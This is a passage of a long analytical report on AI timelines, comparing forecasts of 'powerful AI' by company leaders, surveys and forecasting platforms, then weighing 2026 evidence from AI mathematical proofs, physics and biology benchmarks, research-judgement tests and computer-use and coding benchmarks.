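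If the yearly chance is constant, each year that passes without powerful AI also leaves the forecaster's median three years ahead. Someone who believed this would keep saying "about three years" until powerful AI arrived, so the slow movement of Amodei's dates is weak evidence of bad faith. It would become stronger evidence of bad judgement if it continued for many years, because a process with a 21% yearly chance should rarely take that long.

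### Dates from other companies

In September 2026, OpenAI said in *Research acceleration* that it was aiming for an automated AI researcher by March 2028. This target is narrower than powerful AI, since an automated researcher might fall well short of Nobel level in biology or chemistry. The date is also a goal rather than a forecast. A manager may set a date that the team has only a 30% chance of meeting, because an ambitious date gets work done sooner. Unless OpenAI publishes a probability, the date indicates only that the company considers success possible by then and is organising its research around it.

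Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind used to expect AGI to "start to emerge" between 2030 and 2035, according to a running list of predictions kept by Lockwood. The list also includes a forecast from the chief executive of the Chinese company Baidu, who put AGI more than ten years away. By October 2026, according to The Free Press Journal, Hassabis expected AGI within two to three years, so by late 2028 or late 2029, and described himself as "updating nearer and nearer". He defines AGI as the full range of human cognitive abilities, which allows fewer gaps in ability than Anthropic's definition does. Hassabis and Amodei used to be several years apart, but Hassabis has moved his forecast earlier and Amodei has moved his slightly later, so they are now perhaps a year or two apart.

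Shane Legg gives the clearest probability of any of these leaders. In November 2026, according to Digg, he put the chance of "minimal AGI" before 2028 at over 50%, and provisionally estimated it at 65%. His estimate can't be used as a forecast for powerful AI, because minimal AGI and powerful AI could arrive in either order.

Lists like Lockwood's are convenient but can hide such differences. Lockwood records Amodei's 2024 forecast as one about "superintelligence", which usually means AI far beyond human ability. Amodei did not use that term for his threshold.

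Well-known sceptics can also be closer to the optimists than their reputations suggest. Yann LeCun argues that language models can't reach human-level intelligence and that researchers need a different approach. But Sarma and colleagues report that in October 2024, when he was Meta's chief AI scientist, LeCun wrote that human-level AI "will take several years if not a decade", and he allowed that it could take much longer. He and Amodei disagree sharply about how researchers will get there, but much less about whether it could happen by the mid-2030s.

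### Surveys, panels and markets

Surveys are meant to show what the wider field believes, beyond a few company leaders with obvious interests. In *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence* (Müller and Bostrom, 2016), the median respondent gave a 50% chance of high-level machine intelligence around 2040 to 2050 and a 90% chance by 2075. The question used the less demanding of the two common wordings, which covers most professions rather than all of them.

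The largest survey of AI researchers is *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, by Katja Grace and colleagues, often called the AI Impacts survey after the organisation that ran it. It questioned 2,778 people who had presented work at leading AI conferences. Their combined answers gave a 50% chance that by 2047 machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than humans, and a 50% chance that labour would be fully automated by 2116.

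This survey appeared in a journal in October 2025, so people cite it as a 2025 result, but Grace and colleagues collected the answers in 2023. Respondents had not seen models trained with verifiable rewards or agents that could finish a day's programming. In a similar survey in 2022, the two dates were 2060 and 2164, so they moved 13 and 48 years earlier in a single year, during which OpenAI released ChatGPT. Opinions that changed so much in a year were probably not very firmly held, and the 2047 figure is a poor guide to what the same people would answer now.

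The best recent source is the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), which the Forecasting Research Institute launched in June 2025 to question the same people repeatedly for three years. The panel includes computer scientists, people from the AI industry, economists and policy researchers, as well as members of the public and "superforecasters", people with an excellent record in forecasting tournaments. The experts give their answers far more thought than most surveys get. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025) reports that they spent a median of 44 minutes on each survey and wrote over 460,000 words of explanation in the first three waves.

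The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports the panel's latest answers on AGI, collected from April 20 to May 11, 2026. To count as AGI, a system had to be commercially available and outperform professionals in the top 10% of every mainly non-physical occupation, at limited cost. The institute summarised the result as a median forecast that AGI will occur by 2050.

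That summary leaves out a condition. The median expert first gave an 80% chance that AGI would arrive before 2100 at all, and the 2050 date applies only if it does. The unconditional chance by 2050 is therefore about 0.8 × 0.5, or 40%. The experts' other dates convert in the same way:

- The 25% date of 2039 becomes a 20% chance.
- The 75% date of 2065 becomes a 60% chance.
- The unconditional median falls between 2050 and 2065, at about 2057.

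Multiplying medians is only approximate, since the two questions may have different median experts. Superforecasters also gave 80%, with a slightly earlier conditional median of 2047.

Another peculiarity of the question is that respondents had to predict when more than half of the panel would agree that AGI exists. Someone who expects AGI in 2035 but thinks their colleagues will argue about it until 2040 should answer 2040. The institute had trouble with a similar question in its first report, where the average expert expected 23% of panellists to say in 2030 that the world most resembled a "rapid progress" scenario. The institute originally presented this as a 23% probability of the scenario, and changed its wording after a reader objected.

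Experts on the panel also seem to expect a lot from AI that falls short of AGI. In the same wave, they gave a 24% chance that by 2040 AI's impact would be comparable to that of agriculture, and an 11% chance that it would be comparable to the rise of humans. Together, these give a 35% chance of an impact at least as large as agriculture's by 2040, compared with roughly 20% for AGI by 2039. Impact normally comes after capability, so one would expect the impact figure to be lower. It is higher partly because the impact figures are averages, which a few very high answers can pull up, while the AGI figures are medians. But the gap also suggests that the strict wording of the AGI question ("every" occupation, commercial availability, agreement by the panel) makes the AGI date later than the experts' general outlook would imply.

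The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) explains that the next two waves covered AI's risks and its benefits. The spring answers therefore predate the models of autumn 2026. The institute has asked the same question about impact twice, and over nine months the average answer on a ten-point scale moved towards larger effects, rising by 0.20 for experts and 0.39 for superforecasters.

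Metaculus is a website that combines its users' forecasts and updates the result continuously. Sarma and colleagues report that its median date for AGI moved from about 2070 in 2020 to about 2033 in early 2026. Part of the gap between 2033 and the experts' 2050s comes from differences in what would count as AGI arriving. A forecasting site needs conditions that somebody can check, and Sarma and colleagues point out that such conditions tend to be narrower and easier to meet than AGI as most people understand it.

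Metaculus has a good record on ordinary questions, and other platforms do reasonably well. EconoTimes' *Study Finds Collective Forecasts Tracked Outcomes Across 12 Domains* (2026) describes an analysis of about a million resolved questions and contracts on four platforms. Forecast probabilities generally matched how often events happened, but were systematically biased in some highly consequential areas. The forecasts ran from hours to years ahead, and nobody has a comparable record for unprecedented events decades away. In real-money markets, a bet on 2040 also ties up the money until then, so few people bother to correct a bad price.

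Forecasts can depend as much on who answers as on the question. AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026* gives a median of 2030 for AI that is better than humans at every cognitive task, among people who chose to enter an earlier forecasting survey. This is 17 years earlier than the median in Grace and colleagues' survey, which used a fairly similar threshold but included physical tasks. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* describes the same group as, roughly, junior AI professionals who worry about AI. Three-quarters of them gave more than a 10% chance that such AI would lead to extremely bad outcomes. People who expect powerful AI soon are more likely to enter a survey about AI progress, so the 2030 median is weak evidence of what AI professionals in general believe.

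Epoch AI also reports that 90% of these respondents expected this level of AI by 2040, meaning that their central dates were no later than 2040. This is different from giving it a 90% chance by 2040, because each of them might still have thought a much later date quite possible.

### Why similar questions get answers decades apart

Grace and colleagues' date for full automation is 69 years later than their date for high-level machine intelligence, a gap that is very hard to justify. An occupation consists of tasks, so if machines can do every task better and more cheaply than people, they can do every occupation too. Full automation should therefore come no later than high-level machine intelligence.

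Slow adoption by employers can't explain the gap, because Grace and colleagues asked when all occupations would become fully automatable and told respondents to consider feasibility, not adoption.

More likely, the two phrases bring different things to mind. "Every task" suggests separate, well-defined problems like those in AI benchmarks, while "all occupations" suggests surgeons, nurses, plumbers and judges, and may lead people to look for one job that a machine could never do. Anyone who thinks of such a job will forecast a date decades later, even though "every task" already covers the work in that job.

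The gap is only ten years, instead of 69, for early dates: the combined answers reached a 10% chance in 2027 for every task and in 2037 for every occupation. This makes sense if respondents had some idea of how fast AI might progress if everything went well, but very little idea of how long the last difficulties would take. The 10% figure is also more relevant to a forecast about 2027, and is high enough to be compatible with "could emerge as soon as late 2026 or 2027".

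Sarma and colleagues note that even different framings of a single definition can move the median by 10 to 15 years. For example, a survey can ask for the year in which the chance reaches 50% or for the chance by a stated year. Anyone with settled beliefs should give consistent answers to both questions, so the difference suggests that many respondents form their beliefs while answering.

The level of any survey median deserves little weight, and changes over time in the answer to one fixed question deserve more. Most of those changes have been towards earlier dates. Forecasts moved earlier in the 2022 and 2023 surveys, on Metaculus since 2020, and slightly in the AI Futures Project's model in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026). These shifts are not independent confirmations, since the forecasters are all watching the same releases and reading each other's forecasts.

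### The forecasts side by side

The table gives each forecast in the forecaster's terms but converts periods such as "one to two years" into calendar dates. Where a forecaster gave no number, the table shows the verb or phrase they used.

| Who | When | Threshold | Probability | Date |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amodei, essay | October 2024 | Powerful AI, six properties | "Could" | As early as 2026 |
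| Amodei at Davos, in Gizmodo | January 2025 | Better than almost all humans at almost all things | "Will" | 2026 or 2027 |
| Anthropic, submission | March 2025 | Powerful AI, four properties | "Could" | As soon as late 2026 or 2027 |
| Anthropic, same submission | March 2025 | "Powerful AI technology" | "Will" | By January 2029 |
| Anthropic, blog post | March 2025 | Powerful AI, four properties | "Expect" | Late 2026 or early 2027 |
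| Amodei, essay | January 2026 | Powerful AI, six properties | "Decent chance" | By January 2027 to January 2028 |
| Amodei, interviewed by Patel | February 2026 | "Country of geniuses" | About 50% | By February 2027 to February 2029 |
| Same interview | February 2026 | "Country of geniuses" | 90%, later "99%, 95%" | By February 2036 |
| Amodei, essay | June 2026 | Powerful AI | "Likely", if scaling laws continue | Mid-2027 to mid-2028 |
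| OpenAI | September 2026 | Automated AI researcher | None (a goal) | By March 2028 |
| Hassabis | October 2026 | AGI, full range of human cognition | "Expects" | By late 2028 to late 2029 |
| Legg | November 2026 | Minimal AGI | 65% | Before 2028 |
| Experts, in Müller and Bostrom | Published 2016 | Most professions, at a typical human's level | 50% | 2040 to 2050 |
| AI researchers, in Grace and colleagues | 2023 | Every task, better and more cheaply | 10%; 50% | 2027; 2047 |
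| AI researchers, same survey | 2023 | All occupations automatable | 10%; 50% | 2037; 2116 |
| Metaculus, in Sarma and colleagues | Early 2026 | The site's own criteria for AGI | 50% | About 2033 |
| LEAP experts, in Forecasting Research Institute | April–May 2026 | AGI, as agreed by most of the panel | About 20%; 40%; 60% | 2039; 2050; 2065 |
| LEAP superforecasters | April–May 2026 | As above | About 40% | 2047 |
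| Self-selected forecasters, in AI Futures Project | Survey on progress in 2025 | Every cognitive task | 50% | 2030 |

A common date makes the disagreement easier to see. Legg gives 65% for arrival before 2028, and Grace and colleagues' respondents gave 10% by 2027. For the others, the constant yearly chance used above gives a rough figure for the end of 2027:

- Amodei's ten-year probabilities give 35% to 58%.
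- The Metaculus median gives about 16%.
- The LEAP experts' 20% by 2039 gives about 3%.

The range from 3% to 65% overstates the disagreement about the technology, because Legg's threshold requires much less skill than the panel's and has no condition about cost or commercial release. But different definitions probably don't explain the whole twentyfold gap, since Hassabis's threshold is at least as demanding as the panel's in most respects, and he expects AGI to arrive about twenty years earlier than the median expert does.

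Averaging these numbers would be a mistake because they are answers to different questions, and their mean would not answer any of them. Only Anthropic and Amodei were forecasting powerful AI.

### How much weight each group deserves

Wladawsky-Berger (2025) quotes The Economist's suspicion that AI companies make some of their grandest claims "with at least one eye on marketing". An early date helps a company raise money and hire researchers, since investors and researchers don't want to join too late. It also helps a company make its case to governments. In its submission, Anthropic asked for tighter controls on chip exports and for 50 gigawatts of new power for AI by 2027, and both requests are more urgent if powerful AI is less than two years away.

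Amodei is aware of the problem. In 2024 he wrote that it is "bad for your soul" to spend too much time promoting one's own business, and gave this as a reason for not dwelling on AI's benefits. He also maintains that refusing to sell advanced chips to China would be right even if powerful AI were much further off, so at least one of his policy positions doesn't depend on the date. He doesn't always make the claim that would help sales most, either. He told Patel, "I don't believe we're basically at AGI". Seven months later, by contrast, leaders at OpenAI and Nvidia were announcing its arrival.

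Patel pressed Amodei on whether Anthropic's spending matched his forecast. If a country of geniuses is a year or two away, why doesn't the company buy all the computers it can? Amodei answered that he is much less sure when the revenue will follow than when the technology will arrive. Anthropic's annualised revenue was about $10 billion at the start of 2026 and had been growing tenfold a year. If he bought computers expecting it to reach $1 trillion by the end of 2027, and it reached only $800 billion, he said, the company would go bankrupt. He thought trillions in revenue could come as much as five years after the technology, though he doubted it would take that long.

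This answer is reasonable, but it means Anthropic's spending can't confirm his date. A company that expected powerful AI in 2028 and slow adoption would buy about as many computers as one that expected it in 2032 and fast adoption. Spending across the industry is also weak evidence. Sarma and colleagues point out that the firms investing most are often the ones making the boldest forecasts, and that some may be investing only because they fear falling behind.

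On the other hand, company leaders know things that outsiders don't, because they see models months before release and see how much their own staff rely on them. For *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*, Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026) interviewed 25 leading researchers in August and September 2025. They found academics more sceptical of explosive growth than researchers at the leading AI companies. Inside knowledge could explain this difference, but so could financial interest, or the tendency of people who already believe in early dates to take jobs at AI companies. The interviews can't separate these explanations. Sarma and colleagues also observe that people with similar training in the same organisation often reach very different conclusions from the same data, so inside knowledge doesn't settle the question even among insiders.

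Survey respondents have less to gain from any particular date, but many have thought about it less. Expertise in computer vision or robotics doesn't make someone good at forecasting AI as a whole, and conference authors may have little experience with the most capable agents. Selection can also bias forecasts in either direction, since people who choose AI as a career may be unusually optimistic about it, while a panel that includes economists may give more weight to slow adoption. The panel's superforecasters are better at forecasting in general, but the Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* mentions an earlier study in which both superforecasters and subject experts underestimated progress on three AI benchmarks.

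Expert medians may also depend more on when the question is asked than on the evidence. Analysts of older predictions found that forecasters tend to place AGI about 15 to 25 years ahead whenever they are asked, although Sarma and colleagues warn that the dataset was small. The researchers' median was 24 years away in 2023, and the LEAP experts' conditional median was also 24 years away in 2026, although in those three years AI went from failing at most programming tasks to writing much of the code at leading companies. The questions and the people were different, so this could be a coincidence. But "about 25 years" may partly mean "not soon, but perhaps in my lifetime", and if so it contains little information about 2027.

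For the next two or three years, company leaders' forecasts deserve more weight than the surveys, because leaders can see the systems already in their laboratories and will soon be shown right or wrong. But they also have a stake in early dates, so it is reasonable to read their "will" as "probably" and their "probably" as closer to even odds. For the 2040s and beyond, leaders have no such advantage, and the surveys' wide spread of dates better reflects how uncertain the timing is.

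## Checking for Nobel-level ability in science and mathematics

The first clause of Anthropic's 2025 definition requires AI to at least match Nobel Prize winners in most disciplines, including biology, computer science, mathematics and engineering. In January 2026, no model came close to this level in mathematics. The mathematician Daniel Litt, quoted by The Algorithmic Bridge, rated the models of the time at "about the level of a contest problem". By the end of November, AI had settled several of the field's most famous questions, including the Riemann hypothesis. There is much less evidence from other sciences.

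### The proofs of 2026

On May 20, OpenAI announced that an internal model had answered a question that Paul Erdős posed in 1946: if you draw $n$ dots on a flat sheet, how many pairs can be exactly one centimetre apart? The best known arrangements, based on a square grid, gave only slightly more than $n$ pairs, and Erdős conjectured that no arrangement could do much better. According to OpenAI's announcement, which the user cwmoore quotes in the forum thread *An OpenAI model has disproved a central conjecture in discrete geometry*, the model found arrangements with at least $n^{1+\delta}$ pairs for some fixed $\delta$ above zero and infinitely many values of $n$. Their advantage over the grid therefore keeps growing as $n$ increases.

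The model did this during a routine evaluation, so people seem to have contributed little beyond the question. Quanta Magazine (2026) describes the result as the first historically significant proof by an AI model, and reports that human mathematicians substantially improved on it within weeks. In *Dispatches from the possibly last days of human relevance*, the computer scientist Scott Aaronson mentions a follow-up in which people, inspired by the model's proof, did almost all the work of constructing another counterexample.

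On October 6, OpenAI released papers on 372 open problems, including a proof of the Unique Games Conjecture. The conjecture concerns networks of dots, each of which needs a colour. Every line between two dots has a rule under which the colour at one end determines the colour at the other. The conjecture is that, with enough colours, it is NP-hard to distinguish networks in which almost all the rules can be satisfied together from networks in which almost none can. (An NP-hard problem is at least as hard as thousands of others for which nobody has found a fast method.) As Aaronson (2026) explains in *The Mathocalypse*, the conjecture implies that for many optimisation problems it is also NP-hard to get even slightly closer to the best answer than a standard approximation method does.

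People did little to steer most of the October results. Dent (2026), in *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems*, reports that, according to OpenAI, most came from a single prompt to a single agent. OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* puts the average compute per result at roughly three hours of ChatGPT Pro.

An internal Anthropic model produced another October proof, which refuted two assumptions that computer scientists had long relied on. The standard method for finding three numbers in a list of $n$ that add up to zero takes about $n^2$ steps, and the standard method for finding the shortest route between every pair of $n$ points in a network takes about $n^3$. Researchers had assumed that no method could lower either exponent. *Truly Subquadratic 3SUM and Truly Subcubic APSP...* (Alman and Vassilevska Williams, 2026) presents the model's proof in a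 simpler and stronger form, with exponents of 1.9992 and 2.9995. The practical gain is negligible, since a list of a billion numbers would need less than 2% fewer steps. But many other results depended on the assumptions and have now lost that support.

Vassilevska Williams and a student had come close to this proof years earlier using the same approach, but had given up on it. After seeing the model's proof, Vassilevska Williams gave the student's 2023 notes and two published papers to two publicly available Claude models, and each completed the key step in under half an hour. Without the notes, both models failed in all three of their attempts. At least for those models, most of the difficulty was in knowing which approach to pursue.

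Later in October, OpenAI released a computer-checked proof that pure quantum Yang–Mills theory exists. The theory describes the carriers of the strong nuclear force. Physicists have calculated with it for decades, but nobody had shown that it is mathematically well defined in four dimensions (three of space and one of time). A committee of five outside experts accepted the proof in November. In *Proof by OpenAI of the existence of Quantum Yang-Mills Theory*, Douglas, Gross and colleagues (2026) also objected that OpenAI had not properly credited the earlier human work that the proof builds on. The proof settles half of one of the seven Millennium Prize problems, each worth $1 million. The other half, the mass gap, was still open in late November.

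### The Riemann hypothesis

The Riemann hypothesis dates from 1859 and concerns the points where the zeta function equals zero. Those points determine how regularly prime numbers occur. If the hypothesis is true, the number of primes below $x$ never differs from a known formula by much more than $\sqrt{x}$. One of OpenAI's October proofs had already limited the difference to roughly $x^{7/8}$ (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, *On mass-produced math*, 2026). For $x = 10^{16}$, that limit is 100 trillion, compared with 100 million under the Riemann hypothesis.

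*Learning more about Claude's mathematical capabilities* (Anthropic, 2026) reports that Claude tried and failed to prove the Riemann hypothesis in the summer. On November 20, the Anthropic mathematician Levent Alpöge announced a proof found with Claude. In his account, quoted in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (Mowshowitz, 2026), he had the idea of combining two techniques that worked together in a simplified setting, and he guided Claude to the right place to extend them. From there, in his words, "Claude far outpaced me near the finish line". The proof therefore shows what a leading mathematician and Claude can do together, which is less than Anthropic's definition requires.

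Alpöge published the proof as 17 million lines of Lean, a programming language in which a computer can check every step of an argument. The Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) rules out the possibility that so much code proves something subtly different from the hypothesis or exploits a bug in the checker. Volunteers isolated the standard statement of the hypothesis and used two independent tools to confirm that the code proves exactly that statement. They then ran several separately written checkers on the proof, two of which come with formal proofs that they cannot accept an invalid proof.

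Three days after Alpöge's announcement, Anthropic and OpenAI each released a proof of Valiant's conjecture, a central problem in theoretical computer science. The conjecture concerns two ways of combining the numbers in a square grid, the determinant and the permanent, which differ only in their plus and minus signs. The determinant is quick to compute, but according to Aaronson (2026) in *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen*, the new proofs show that the number of additions and multiplications needed to compute the permanent grows faster than any power of the grid's size.

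### Does mathematics meet the standard?

Within six months, AI has produced major results in number theory, geometry and complexity theory, and two companies used it to prove the same conjecture on the same day. Luck cannot explain this record. Leech and colleagues rate at least three of the October results as "Fields Medal level", and no living mathematician has had a comparable six months.

Most attempts still fail, however. Leech and colleagues report that OpenAI's model tried about 4,000 problems to get its 372 results, a rate of 9%. OpenAI describes 63% of those results as full solutions, or about 6% of the problems tried. Only 42% had a complete Lean certificate when Leech and colleagues wrote, four days after the release. By then OpenAI had withdrawn three proofs and repaired fourteen.

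A 6% success rate on major open problems is still far beyond any human mathematician. But the successes are less useful if they are hard to tell apart from the failures. In mathematics, a computer can often check which answers are correct. In a field with no such check, a system that produced fifteen plausible but wrong theories for every correct one would be much less useful than a laureate, even if its correct theories were brilliant.

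The AI papers can also be very hard to follow. In text messages published on Aaronson's blog, *Shtetl-Optimized*, Dana Moshkovitz, a complexity theorist who worked on the Unique Games Conjecture for years, says the proof uses a completely new construction but that she found the paper impossible to read without AI help. The mathematician Kevin Buzzard, quoted by McBurnett (2026) in *After the heroes*, makes a similar complaint about the Riemann hypothesis: "we don't even know why the theorem is true".

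De Toffoli and Duede go further in *AI's Riemann "proof" is an empty triumph*, arguing that a proof should give people insight and that the AI proofs have not done so. This is a reasonable view of what mathematics is for, but a weak objection to the claim about ability. A system that settles the Riemann hypothesis has done something mathematicians had failed to do since 1859, even if its proof gives people no insight. Understanding can also come later. Quanta Magazine's *AI Proved the Quasi-Riemann Hypothesis. What Happens Now?* (2026) reports that human experts have already worked through the October result on prime numbers, and that one of them called its implications "staggering".

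A better objection is that people posed all of these problems. The Harvard mathematician Lauren Williams told The Washington Post (2026) that it is a misconception to think mathematicians just pull conjectures from a box and try to prove them. They also decide which conjectures are worth posing. AI has matched or passed the best people at solving problems, but it has not yet shown the same ability to find problems that reshape a field.

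### Physics: excellent calculation, little direction

The most informative test in physics is *TheoPhysEval* (Chandra, Mahajan and colleagues, 2026). Specialists contributed 50 problems from current research whose answers were not public. A typical problem would take a world expert in the right specialty about a day or less. Each answer was hard to guess and usually a number, so a program could grade it. The AI agents could search the web and write code, and had eight hours for most problems.

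OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved 49 of the 50 problems, at a cost of $116 for the whole set. Chandra and colleagues had at first marked several more of its answers wrong, but when they checked, they found that the errors were in the human solutions. Astra and Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 each solved 46 without web access, which suggests that the models have memorised much of the physics literature. Each agent attempted the set only once, so Astra's true success rate could plausibly be as low as 90%. Even that rate would hardly change the conclusion, because no single physicist could attempt more than a fraction of these problems.

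Other tests gave similar results. In *LLMs Can Tackle High Energy Theoretical Physics, yet Gaps Remain* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2026), the strongest models scored above 95% on 75 problems in quantum field theory. For *How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?*, Ansari, Sun and colleagues (2026) had experts regrade the leading physics benchmarks and found that these were close to saturated.

But the problems in *TheoPhysEval* are ones a supervisor might give a new graduate student. Chandra and colleagues call them "turn-the-crank" problems, in which a known technique extends a known result. They had also advised contributors to publish anything important instead of submitting it, so the set could not contain a breakthrough. A correct numerical answer can also come from a faulty argument. *PHYRD* (2026), a benchmark in which models derive results and rework them under changed assumptions, found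 that the remaining failures include missing arguments and mistakes about theoretical structure, as well as algebra slips.

Chandra and colleagues also note that agents had made no notable breakthrough in theoretical physics. The Yang–Mills proof doesn't really change this, since it gives a rigorous basis to a theory that physicists already trusted and makes no new predictions. In the experience of Chandra's group, agents asked to invent problems focus on details that physicists find uninteresting, and are poor at switching to an easier but equally interesting question when the first is too hard. The group admits that it can't quantify this. There is at least one counterexample from mathematics. After failing to prove the Riemann hypothesis in the summer, Claude made progress on a related question, raising the share of the zeta function's zeros known to satisfy the hypothesis from 41.6% to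 67.2%.

### Biology: one step in a long process

In biology, the best recent evidence comes from OpenAI's *GPT-6 models demonstrate intrinsic protein-design capabilities* (November 2026). General-purpose GPT-6 models used reasoning and code to design new proteins, which biologists usually do with specialised AI. In laboratory tests, proteins based on GPT-6.2's designs showed evidence of binding across five targets. UA.News's *OpenAI says 11% of protein designs bound to targets* (2026) reports that about 11% of the designs bound.

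An 11% hit rate is more useful than it sounds. If each design had the same independent chance, a laboratory that tested 20 of them would have a 90% chance of finding at least one that binds:

$$1 - 0.89^{20} \approx 0.90$$

The hits may cluster on the easier targets. Specialised models also helped supply sequences and choose candidates, so the figure does not measure GPT-6.2 alone. To judge how impressive the figure is, we would need to know leading protein designers' hit rate on the same five targets.

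The larger gap is between this task and a laureate's work. Binding to a target is an early step towards a drug, and most proteins that bind will fail later for reasons nobody can calculate in advance. Biologists win Nobel Prizes mainly for finding out how living things work. That means proposing a mechanism, thinking of an experiment that could disprove it and interpreting messy results, none of which the protein study tested.

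### Judging which research is worth doing

*TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, August 2026) measures research judgement more directly. Models chose between two proposals for AI safety research in each of 92 pairs. The best model agreed with experts 60% of the time, compared with an estimated 77% for humans. Random guessing would score at least 60% about 4% of the time, and testing several models makes it more likely that one would score this well by chance. The result is therefore only weak evidence that any of the models had research judgement.

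In *GPT-6.2 Astra scores below chance on TASTE...*, Sarah Wang repeated the test in November with newer models. Two scored near chance and one scored below it. This suggests that judgement didn't improve during months in which AI's mathematical ability improved enormously, though 92 pairs are too few to show that it got worse.

The test is a limited guide to other sciences because it covers one young field and its answer key consists of expert opinions about proposals, not records of which projects succeeded. The human score of 77% implies that experts often disagree. A model with unusual but excellent judgement could therefore score badly, although nobody has shown that this happened.

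### Will other sciences follow mathematics?

On one reading, mathematics is just the first field in which AI has reached Nobel-level ability, and others will follow. Mowshowitz quotes the AI safety researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky, who argues that the methods behind the Riemann proof should make AI "very good at anything you can definitely test". Recent forecasting errors are a reason to take this view seriously. A week before the proof, the Metaculus forecast for it was 2035, and in July it had been in the 2040s. Williams (2026) reports in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* that superforecasters had given a 10% chance that anyone would solve another Millennium problem by the end of the year. People who are confident that Nobel-level biology is a decade away may also be overestimating how long it will take.

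On the other reading Williams describes, the intelligence needed to prove the Riemann hypothesis may not extend far beyond abstract fields such as mathematics and coding. AI could then solve the hardest mathematical problems and still struggle to plan a wedding.

The two readings conflict less than they seem to, because Yudkowsky's claim covers only what people can test. Reinforcement learning from verifiable rewards needs huge numbers of checked attempts, so its usefulness in each science depends on the resources each test requires. A million checks in mathematics take some computer time, while in biology they might require a million experiments. Models could avoid some of those experiments by learning from old data or simulations, or by applying general reasoning skills learned in mathematics.

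The evidence so far fits this account. AI is now excellent at calculation in physics, which is easy to check. It is useful but often wrong on protein binding, which is slower to check, and it performs at about the level of chance on research judgement, which has no quick check. AI's progress in mathematics is therefore probably a good guide to its progress in theoretical physics and in the parts of chemistry that computers can simulate well. It is a poor guide to fields in which the hard part is deciding what to test. A breakthrough in training on slow or uncertain feedback would be a stronger sign of Nobel-level ability in biology than a proof of another famous theorem.

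### The verdict by field

If the first clause requires laureate-level ability in all four disciplines that Anthropic names, public evidence does not show that any system meets it as of December 2026. Unreleased models might be better, but their developers have published little about these models' work outside mathematics.

| Field | Verdict | Missing evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | Met for solving problems that people pose | New questions or theories from AI that mathematicians adopt, and papers that experts can read unaided |
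| Computer science | Met for theory, open for the experimental side | Projects in which AI chooses the direction and measured results show that it chose well |
| Physics | Met for well-defined calculations, open for research as a whole | A new prediction that experiments confirm, or a line of research that physicists consider important |
| Biology | Open, with early signs of useful skill | Hypotheses recorded before the experiments, with a success rate at least as good as leading biologists' |
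| Engineering | Open, with no comparable test | Complete designs that engineers build and compare blind with the work of the best human teams |

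## Checking for autonomous digital work and control of physical tools

The other three clauses of Anthropic's 2025 definition cover using digital interfaces, working alone for up to weeks and controlling physical equipment.

Published tests of digital work differ mainly in how much of the job people do before the AI starts. In the most structured tests, people have already chosen the goal, gathered the files and written a program to check the result. In the least structured, they give the AI a bank account and a shop to run.

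### Using a computer

The original *OSWorld* benchmark contains 369 tasks in real computer applications, and scripts check the results. According to LLM Stats, people completed 72% of the tasks when the benchmark came out, and the best model 12%. By June 2026, gentic.news, a site that tracks agents, listed about ten models above the human score on OSWorld-Verified, a revised version, led by Claude Opus 4.7 with 82.8%. Someone who used the same applications every day would probably do better than 72%.

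Mengqi Yuan and colleagues at the University of Hong Kong have since built a much harder successor with 108 longer tasks. The median task takes a skilled person about 1.6 hours, according to Epoch AI's *OSWorld 2.0*. An agent gets 500 steps per task and must pass all of the task's checkpoints, about 27 of them, to complete it. Even the best models score low.

All-or-nothing scoring can hide how much of the work an agent gets right. An agent that passed each checkpoint 95% of the time, independently of the others, would complete only a quarter of the tasks. But strict scoring does not fully explain the agents' failures. Snorkel AI's *Computer Use* reports that the best agents complete almost nothing on the longest tasks, however many steps they get.

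*OSWorld2.0* finds that agents fail because they lose track of constraints, miss information that arrives midway through a task, don't check their work, and guess when they should ask the user. They rarely fail because they can't operate the screen. The guessing is directly relevant to the autonomy clause, which requires a system to ask for clarification when needed.

So AI systems nearly meet the clause on interfaces for ordinary office and web applications. It is more doubtful that they do for specialist software, as the results from freelance work below suggest.

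### Assignments with a brief

OpenAI's GDPval consists of computer-based assignments written by experienced professionals in 44 occupations, from estate agents to financial advisers. Graders compare the AI's answer with a professional's. Wiblin reports that in September 2025 the best models beat the professionals about 40% of the time. By July 2026, graders preferred the professional's answer over the one from Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 less than 5% of the time.

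That is a huge change in ten months, but people graded the first set of answers and AI graded the later ones. Wiblin is confident that the models improved a lot, because less than a year earlier AI graders also preferred the human answers. It is less clear that human graders would be so one-sided. The assignments are also single, well-defined tasks, while in most jobs part of the difficulty is working out what the task should be.

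FrontierCode 2.0 leaves more for the AI to work out. Cognition, the company that makes the coding agent Devin, designed it to test whether a project's maintainer would accept an AI's change to the code. Cognition's *FrontierCode 2.0* (2026) contrasts its informal requests with a task from another benchmark, Terminal-Bench 4.0, in which the model has to replace part of a software library with code that runs at least 5,000 times faster. The instructions for that task specify what to build, what to leave out and how the hidden test will measure speed. In FrontierCode, if the request mentions a bug in one part of the code and the same bug exists in a neighbouring part, a good solution fixes both.

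More than 20 maintainers of open-source projects wrote the tasks and marking criteria, spending over 40 hours on each task. A solution that fails any essential criterion gets zero, and other solutions get a weighted score. In the newest results, Fable 5.2 scored 49.1% and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 42.8% (Franzen, 2026, *Anthropic releases Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2*).

These percentages are averages of partial marks, so maintainers would not necessarily accept 49% of Fable's changes. There is also no human score for comparison. In 80% of the tasks, Cognition's reference solution differs from the change the project adopted, partly because Cognition's reviewers kept finding subtle flaws in the originals. Some human programmers whose work was good enough for the project would therefore probably lose marks too.

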